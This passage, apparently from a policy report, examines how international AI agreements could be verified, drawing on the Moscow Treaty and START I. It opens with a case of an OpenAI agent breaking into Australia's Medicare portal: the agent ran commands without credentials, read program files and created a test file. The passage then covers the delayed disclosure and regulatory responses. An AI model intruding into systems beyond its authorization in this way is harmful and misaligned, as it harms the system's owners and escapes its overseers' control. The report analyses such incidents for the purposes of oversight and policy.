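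The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI's notice to the Australian authorities said that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The company described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

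The dates below are Australian. Most of them come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on government emails and text messages. The last is from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
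| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

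The email arrived 83 days after the breach, whether both are dated in Australian or US time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives dates 84 days apart because it uses the US date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email, 10 September. In Australia, the agent broke in at about four or five in the morning on 19 June, and the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The US dates were 18 June and 9 September.

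For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach in a review of old training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have looked. For at least the other 29 days, it knew and did not tell Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

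A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the second part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and had discovered this one on 12 August, Australia would have heard on about day 57. Australia would have heard sooner only if OpenAI had monitored its agents while they were running, which OpenAI says it now does. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon testified that an alarm goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not, and that the company had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. So a company can report quickly when it has the monitoring and wants to. But OpenAI was then about to face a public inquiry, so its speed that week is weak evidence of what it would do without outside scrutiny.

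Services Australia already had evidence in its server logs, but nobody had thought to look there until staff learned from the email what to look for. They then searched the logs for anything the model had done that OpenAI had not mentioned. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Notices under START I were useful in much the same way, because they gave analysts something to compare with their satellite pictures.

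Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The agency rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. The agency's head of information security also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. He had reason to, since a flaw in a government server is safer to discuss once it has been fixed. But a government that receives a report may want to keep it quiet for a while, which matters to any third country that depends on publication.

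The case is some evidence for self-reporting, because OpenAI disclosed something that Australia would probably never have found. But outsiders know only about the incidents that companies have disclosed, so they cannot calculate what share of all incidents these are. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. That is better than an assurance from a company that had not looked, but Australia has no access to the transcripts and could test the claim only against its own server logs.

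Parliament did more than any AI agreement to establish the facts. The timeline is public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and the responsible minister released almost 100 pages on 23 November. The government did not release the findings of its own review, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. Neither a court nor the police have examined whether OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news report, describes the agent as having broken no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

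### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. A government cannot warn another about a breach that its own companies have not reported, so the channel depends on the kind of reporting that was so slow in the Medicare case.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, had just finished a two-day summit in Washington "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House instead published a fact sheet announcing a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue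 amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Neither measure limits what the two countries may build. Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control but proposed no way to verify this.

This leaves a verifier to check whether the governments meet and whether each warns the other when something goes wrong. Meetings are easy to check if the governments announce them, but a verifier cannot check the warnings until the governments define an incident. The White House gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

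Six weeks later, little had changed. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state news agency, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

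Specialists disagree about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese statistics portal as OpenAI's agent broke into Medicare's, Washington would have had to warn Beijing under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's, because Australian ministers judged the harm in the Medicare case to be minor. Until the governments choose a threshold, either could stay silent about such a case and claim to have kept its word.

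Even with an agreed threshold, Beijing could not tell whether Washington's silence meant that it had nothing to report, was hiding something, or had not heard from its own companies. Triolo argues that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before setting a threshold for telling each other. He is right about the order, because if an American company took as long to tell Washington as OpenAI took to tell Australia, the warning would reach Beijing nearly three months after the event, however good the hotline was.

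Even if a warning arrived, the other government might not know whether to believe it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The most useful message the channel could carry is that an intrusion was an accident, but a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message, and the victim's logs might look the same in both cases. To be believed, the sender might have to hand over records of what the agent had been asked to do, which could reveal how the company trains its models. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

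The countries would have more to rely on than each other's word, because each can examine its own networks after an intrusion and each has intelligence services. Neither source depends on the agreement, so both would remain available if it collapsed. But they are much better at detecting an attack on a country's own systems than at establishing what happened inside a foreign laboratory.

The announced terms contain no expiry date. They also contain no procedure for disputes, so a government could raise a complaint only in the dialogue or through ordinary diplomacy. The Moscow Treaty's commission rarely met, even though it was legally required to meet twice a year, and the new dialogue rests on a weaker commitment. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still sees some value in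 the dialogue, because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Such a modest arrangement can be worth having, as long as neither government mistakes it for evidence about what the other is building.

### The pledges on embedded evaluators

Outsiders could learn more if they worked inside the companies. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay committing the company to accept embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company.

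The main advantage of an evaluator on the premises is that they could examine records no foreign government can see. Services Australia had the logs of one server, while OpenAI had a transcript of everything its agent did. But finding the right transcript can require a large search. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company said in the week before the Australian hearing of 6 October that it was searching about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

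An evaluator who read transcripts at random would be very unlikely to find a breach. Suppose OpenAI's agents had carried out one billion runs, and 100 of them, one for each of 100 affected organisations, contained a break-in. The chance of finding at least one break-in in a random sample of *n* runs is about 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^*n*. With a sample of one million runs, the chance would be less than 10 per cent, and the evaluator would need about 30 million runs to reach 95 per cent. Sampling was more likely to catch a large violation in missile inspections, because there were only a few hundred missiles and such a violation would have involved many of them, whereas a single agent run can do serious harm.

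The evaluator would therefore have to search all the runs with software, as OpenAI does with help from its own AI models. If the evaluator used those models and OpenAI's processors, the search would be only partly independent. One remedy would be to hide some known break-ins among the records and see whether OpenAI's search found them. Another would be to give the evaluator enough money and computing power to run a separate search.

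Access to records is also less useful if the evaluator cannot tell anyone what they contain. A verifier would want to know who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they may publish without the company's approval, whether they may warn a foreign government about a breach of its systems, and whether the company can dismiss them. START I's inspectors worked for and reported to the other government. An evaluator who is contracted by the company and reports to its board would be closer to the auditor in the White House accord.

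The two pledges are voluntary, so they last only as long as the companies keep them. Anything more durable, such as a right of access that survives a change of chief executive, would require a statute.

### Laws that could supply the data

START I required Russia to provide information about its forces, whatever Russia thought of the Moscow Treaty. A law could likewise require companies to provide information for checking an AI agreement. It would have to cover the right companies, stay in force as long as the agreement did, and allow the authority that collected the information to share it with whoever was checking compliance.

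The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grants the broadest powers of the laws considered here. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, including American companies. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.

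Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The White House accord contains no such powers of inspection. The Act has no expiry date, though the EU's legislators can amend it.

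The European Commission's evaluations would fit the accord imperfectly because they check whether a model's provider complies with European law, just as START I's inspectors checked START I's figures rather than the Moscow Treaty's. An American company that ignored its own auditor might break its promise under the accord without breaking any European rule.

The Medicare breach shows two further gaps. The Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and the agent that broke into the portal ran on an unreleased model, so the AI Office probably could not have demanded the transcripts. The Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, violations of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that exposed aggregate statistics and file names would probably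 not qualify.

Even if the AI Office had received a report, it could not have freely passed it to the Australian government. The Act requires European authorities to keep such information confidential. They may exchange it with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. START I gave the United States a right to Russia's data, whereas a government outside the EU would first have to negotiate such an arrangement, and the Commission could still decide not to share a particular file.

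Illinois will require independent frontier AI audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Unlike the auditors in the White House accord, these will have a statute behind them. But the first audits will come at least fifteen months after the companies signed the accord. The Moscow Treaty had the opposite problem, because START I's data ran out before the treaty's limit fell due. Congress could also override the Illinois law before the audits begin. And the audits will test compliance with Illinois's requirements, so a foreign government would need access to the findings and some way to relate them to a different promise.

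Australia may be the next to act. On 10 November, Albanese announced that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and would require AI companies to report breaches. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that a new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

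The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. The third is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the published review creates no new duty and sets no reporting rule or start date. HeadTopics reports that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible because the government depends on companies to find most incidents, and fining them for every report would discourage them from looking.

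The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. Until parliament passes it, the companies can decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a breach, as both acknowledged.

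## How far the Moscow Treaty is a guide to AI agreements

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements often look to nuclear arms control, but they rarely discuss the Moscow Treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls START I perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI and mentions the Moscow Treaty only as the agreement that came after it, though the two were in force together for six and a half years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the Moscow Treaty among the START treaties, which it describes as including "various verification and transparency mechanisms", though this was not true of the Moscow Treaty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Negotiating Stability* reports on an analyst who drew lessons from the treaty, but these were about the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

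Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that START I, while in force, made up for the Moscow Treaty's lack of verification. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I expired. They still expected Russia to comply, because its arsenal was so expensive to maintain. The Moscow Treaty's value as a precedent therefore depends largely on whether the parties to an AI agreement would have similar incentives to comply.

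### The case for a light agreement

People who favour light agreements can point out that the Moscow Treaty took about four months to negotiate. New START took a year, and its negotiators missed the deadline. A slow negotiation would be a bigger problem for AI, because the systems might change before the rules took effect.

The Moscow Treaty was quick to negotiate because the United States had already chosen its warhead number and the negotiators left out the subjects they could not agree on. Governments could write an AI agreement just as quickly if it required the parties to do only what they already intended.

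Both sides also reduced their forces early. The American count was below 2,200 more than three years before the deadline, and Russia's declaration of February 2011 was consistent with the limit under most ways of counting its bombers. But both governments wanted these reductions anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI developers have the opposite incentive, because one that continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Anthropic is one of the competing developers, but it has little reason to exaggerate the temptation to cheat, since it would like the option of a pause.

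Some promises about AI resemble the Russian reductions. A company has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, so it might keep an unverified promise to guard them. But a promise to stop training more capable models would require the company to give up something it wants.

The halt in inspections in December 2009 is a weak guide to a first AI agreement, although supporters of light agreements can also say that nothing went badly wrong. American analysts had fifteen years of START I data, and most of the missiles on Russia's last list were still there a year later. The two governments were also negotiating a successor treaty, so a side that cheated in 2010 had to expect inspectors back before long. The parties to a first AI agreement would have neither earlier data nor an expectation that inspections would resume.

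An unverified treaty can fail badly when one party wants what it forbids. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspection process. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while party to it, until defectors exposed the programme. Baker found a similar pattern in nuclear agreements, where Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under international safeguards designed to check only the facilities a state had declared. The strongest verification systems have had no known major failure, though he cautions that few states have tried to defeat them and that the public would not know about a failure that was kept secret.

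Light agreements might still be useful as a first step. The International Atomic Energy Agency's earliest safeguards covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that has the legal authority to expand.

The Moscow Treaty came after a treaty with much stronger verification, and its commission had no power to add any, so it was not a first step toward verification. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. When New START restored inspections, its negotiators drew on START I. A light AI agreement would be a better first step if it gave a named body the power to require data later, without a new round of ratification.

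### What a verifier has to observe

Russia declared 809 missiles and bombers in July 2009, and satellites could find nearly all of them. Large data centres are also visible, because of their cooling equipment and electricity demand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

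The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, located about 3 million of them, or 15 per cent. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could probably find more. Even so, American analysts in 2009 had a far more complete list of Russian missiles than anyone now has of AI chips.

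AI would be easier to monitor than missiles in one respect. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Monitors at a few factories could count new chips, much as the Americans at Votkinsk counted new missiles, but they could not account for the millions of chips already sold.

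A verifier can find a data centre without learning what its owner is training there. An AI treaty could borrow from START I's attributed warheads and count every chip in a data centre as if it were used for training. Others could check this maximum, but it would include chips used only to answer customers' questions, just as START I counted empty submarine tubes.

Another option is to make large training runs physically impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them. The chips could still do other work, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train one large model together. START I's requirement to replace a missile's warhead platform after a large reduction worked in a similar way.

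The comparison with missiles is weakest after a violation. American inspectors who returned to Russia in April 2011 could still examine missiles that Russia had deployed in 2010. An inspector who reached a data centre sixteen months after a forbidden training run would find the same chips doing something else, and would need records that the owner could not have altered. Extra warheads also stay on their missiles until a crew removes them, and inspectors can confirm the removal, but a trained model is a set of files, and nobody can prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime that detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

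Research is even harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers produced about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. That is less than a thousandth of the capacity that satellites can reliably detect. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips eventually, which would make it easier to find.

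Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", while Daley calls a large run a reasonably visible industrial event. Each is right about a different part of the problem, because a developer would struggle to hide a building with 100,000 chips but could easily misdescribe what the chips were doing.

An agreement might instead limit what AI systems can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no equivalent way to detect whether an AI system will cause harm, and examining models' internal workings has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. A limit on chips or computing would avoid this problem, but it might become a poor guide to danger as developers learn to build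 more capable systems with fewer chips or less computing.

### More parties and higher stakes

The Moscow Treaty had two parties, and each government knew where its own warheads were. An agreement on advanced AI would probably need many more parties. Finke assumes that all NATO members and China would sign, and that some states able to develop advanced AI might still stay out. Daley analyses an agreement between the United States and China alone, but treats this as a simplification because other countries also have relevant chips and cloud services. The need for five countries to agree was one obstacle to extending START I, which suggests how hard it could be to get many parties to agree on AI.

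Koopmanschap and Barten expect more actors to be able to break an agreement, and hidden sites to become harder to detect, as developers find ways to train capable models with fewer chips. The violator might be a company acting without its government's knowledge, in which case the government could honestly deny a breach on its own territory.

By the reasoning Gates gave senators, a few hundred undetected Russian warheads would have changed little, because American submarines at sea could still retaliate. With AI, the harm from an undetected breach depends on how long a lead lasts and what the leading country can do with it. In Daley's analysis, if neither side expects a small lead to last, both may gain from warning each other about large training runs. But if a lead could become permanent, the country in front has little reason to accept monitoring.

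Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose both countries promised to stop, the United States kept its promise, and China secretly continued at its usual pace for fourteen months. China would catch up after seven months and finish seven months ahead. This probably overstates its gain, because a secret project would have fewer chips and no new American models to learn from. But it shows why a gap in verification that was tolerable in 2010 might not be for AI.

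### Fourteen months of AI progress

According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI systems can complete at least half the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, has been doubling roughly every four months. START I expired fourteen months before New START entered into force. In a gap that long, task length would double 3.5 times, growing by a factor of about 11.3. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Fourteen months later, on this trend, the best systems would complete tasks of about 136 hours, or more than three working weeks.

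The result is sensitive to the doubling time, so the table also includes the slower trend Anthropic gives for earlier years and the faster one implied by two of its models.

| Basis | Doubling time | Doublings in 14 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | 7 months | 2 | 4-fold |
| Recent trend | 4 months | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| From Claude Opus 3 (4 minutes, March 2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, two years later) | 3.2 months | 4.4 | 21-fold |

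Russia's missile force changed far less. The official figures from before and after the gap are not comparable, because START I's list included empty launchers. The closest available comparison is between an independent count of 608 missiles and bombers in July 2009 and Russia's declaration of 521 in February 2011, a fall of 14 per cent over nineteen months. Even at the highest planned rate, Russia would have built only about 35 new missiles in fourteen months, or 7 per cent of the declared force.

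The number of deployed warheads could have increased faster than the number of missiles. By the estimates for 2009, American missiles had room for about 3,100 more warheads. Loading all of those warheads would have raised the deployed total from 2,126 to about 5,200, roughly two and a half times as many. That is less than the fourfold growth in the slowest row of the table, and it assumes crews could have finished the work in fourteen months.

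The comparison has serious limits. It compares a number of weapons with a score on a set of tests, and a system that completes tasks eleven times as long is not necessarily eleven times as dangerous. The tests may not be able to measure further progress. METR, which runs them, found that a model called Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. That was near the most METR could measure without new tasks, so it could not have confirmed a figure of 136 hours. The trend may also slow, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely.

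The AI figures also describe companies racing openly, while the Russian figures describe a force in decline. Scher expects that an agreement making certain AI research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. If he is right, progress during a gap in monitoring would be much slower than the table suggests.

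How often a verifier needs information depends on what the agreement limits. START I's data arrived every six months. On the recent trend, the length of task that AI can complete would almost triple in that time, so a limit on capability would need more frequent checks. A limit on chips could be checked less often, because large data centres take months to build. According to Finke, the fastest one completed so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at the largest scale would take twelve.

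He uses these times to recommend four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement. If a state outside the agreement started building a large data centre, a party that gave notice could leave in time to stay ahead of it. The Moscow Treaty required three months' notice. A notice period also gives the remaining parties warning, but if the recent trend continues, the length of the tasks AI systems can handle could double by the end of four months.

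### What researchers consider ready

In 2023 Baker was cautiously optimistic about one kind of agreement, rules on training AI with thousands of specialised chips. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, which such rules would affect. Each chip would contain a device such as a log that reveals tampering, and inspectors would check that the devices were present and intact. He argued that the likely objections resembled those nuclear negotiators had overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their missile bases were, and under New START soft covers let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design. But engineers still had to develop methods that protected companies' secrets at an acceptable cost.

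*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing.

| Method | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on the connections between chips | A check of the data exchanged against the work declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
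| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, to see whether the declared work adds up | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted computing centre |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and other secret information | Hard for other countries to check |

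Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the three technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government that signed an AI agreement now would therefore depend mainly on intelligence and informants. The United States also depended on its own intelligence in 2010, but it could compare what it found with old data from START I.

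Work published in 2026 suggests that much of the technical gap remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, including meters built into chips and ways to prove how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record what a computing cluster does when the two sides do not trust the same processors. It does not consider whether the work an owner declares is permitted.

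Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known data centres, because inspectors who could not verify what the chips were doing could always stop a violation by having the power cut. That would also stop legitimate work, so governments may be reluctant to agree to it. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare pay less attention to finding hidden chips, which they expect to become impossible first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

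Better technology may also make an agreement harder to reach. According to Daley, data that confirm compliance can also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country could expand its computing. A government that fears this will restrict access. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. He cites the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

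Daley proposes that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. The agreement he examines would require each country to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but would not cap AI development. Some Pentagon officials had a similar idea in 2002, when they considered a binding agreement on verification with no binding limit on warheads. An AI agreement of this kind could help the two countries build up the kind of data that the Moscow Treaty's parties already had from START I.

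Checks on chip exports may be available sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the United States could introduce these methods in about a year, and suggest that they could also help to monitor future AI agreements. The parties would then be borrowing data from a system with a different purpose, as the parties to the Moscow Treaty did with START I. But START I gave both sides information, whereas American export checks would give Washington information about chips abroad without giving Beijing any about chips in the United States.
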